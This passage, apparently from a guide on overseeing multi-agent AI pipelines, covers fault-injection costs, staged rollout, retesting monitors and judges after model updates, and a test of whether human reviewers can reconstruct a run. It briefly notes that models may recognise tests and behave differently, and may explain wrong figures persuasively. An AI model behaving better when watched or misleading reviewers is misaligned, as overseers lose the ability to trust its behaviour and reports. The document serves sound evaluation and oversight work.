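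### Why system tests cost so much

The report pipeline has three handoffs. Testing five faults at each handoff, ten times on each of 20 filings, takes 3,000 runs, or about $3,000 at $1 a run. Testing every pair of those 15 faults would take another 21,000 runs. The team also has to build test copies of the outside systems and have people examine the results. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of agents, so most teams can test only the faults that seem most likely or most harmful.

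Even an expensive test may differ from real use. Recent models often consider that they may be under test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and a small range of actions in a closed environment, then expanding both in stages. The report pipeline could start with old filings, move on to new filings without publishing anything, and then publish a few routine reports with human approval. The team should decide in advance which results would justify moving to the next stage and which would require going back.

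### What to test again after a model update

After a model update, the team should first run the whole pipeline on a fixed set of filings, then repeat the fault tests at the handoffs into and out of the updated agent.

When an agent's model is updated, the team should use seeded errors to retest every gate, judge and monitor that reads the agent's output, even if none of them has changed. The new model may make different errors or explain wrong figures more convincingly. Human reviewers also need new seeded errors based on the new model's mistakes. If the update affects a judge instead, the team should test that judge on both seeded errors and correct reports before comparing its new scores with old ones.

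The full set of fault tests can usually wait for a bigger change, such as new permissions, a different layout or a new shared memory. The team should set some test cases aside, because if it repeatedly adjusts prompts to pass the same cases, the results will stop being a good guide to performance on new ones.

### The reconstruction test

Reviewers may catch many seeded errors and still be unable to explain what happened in a run. Reid and colleagues propose testing this by selecting finished runs and asking reviewers what happened, why, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have stepped in. The test measures how accurate the answers were, how long they took, which handoffs the reviewers missed and how confident they were.

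A good test case is the run in which the researcher got the correct revenue figure from the finance agent and the report contains no errors. Using the trace and their usual tools, reviewers have to say where the 420 came from, whose permissions gave access to it and when someone could have blocked the request. A reviewer who answers "page 41 of the filing" has probably guessed from the report without following the trace.

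The team should test reviewers on runs with injected faults or runs it has already investigated thoroughly, so that it knows the right answers. If most reviewers miss the same handoff, the record or the viewing tool probably makes it hard to see. If only one reviewer misses it, that person may need more training. If reviewers need two hours to work out what happened, they cannot finish during a 15-minute hold on a report, so they should stop the run first.
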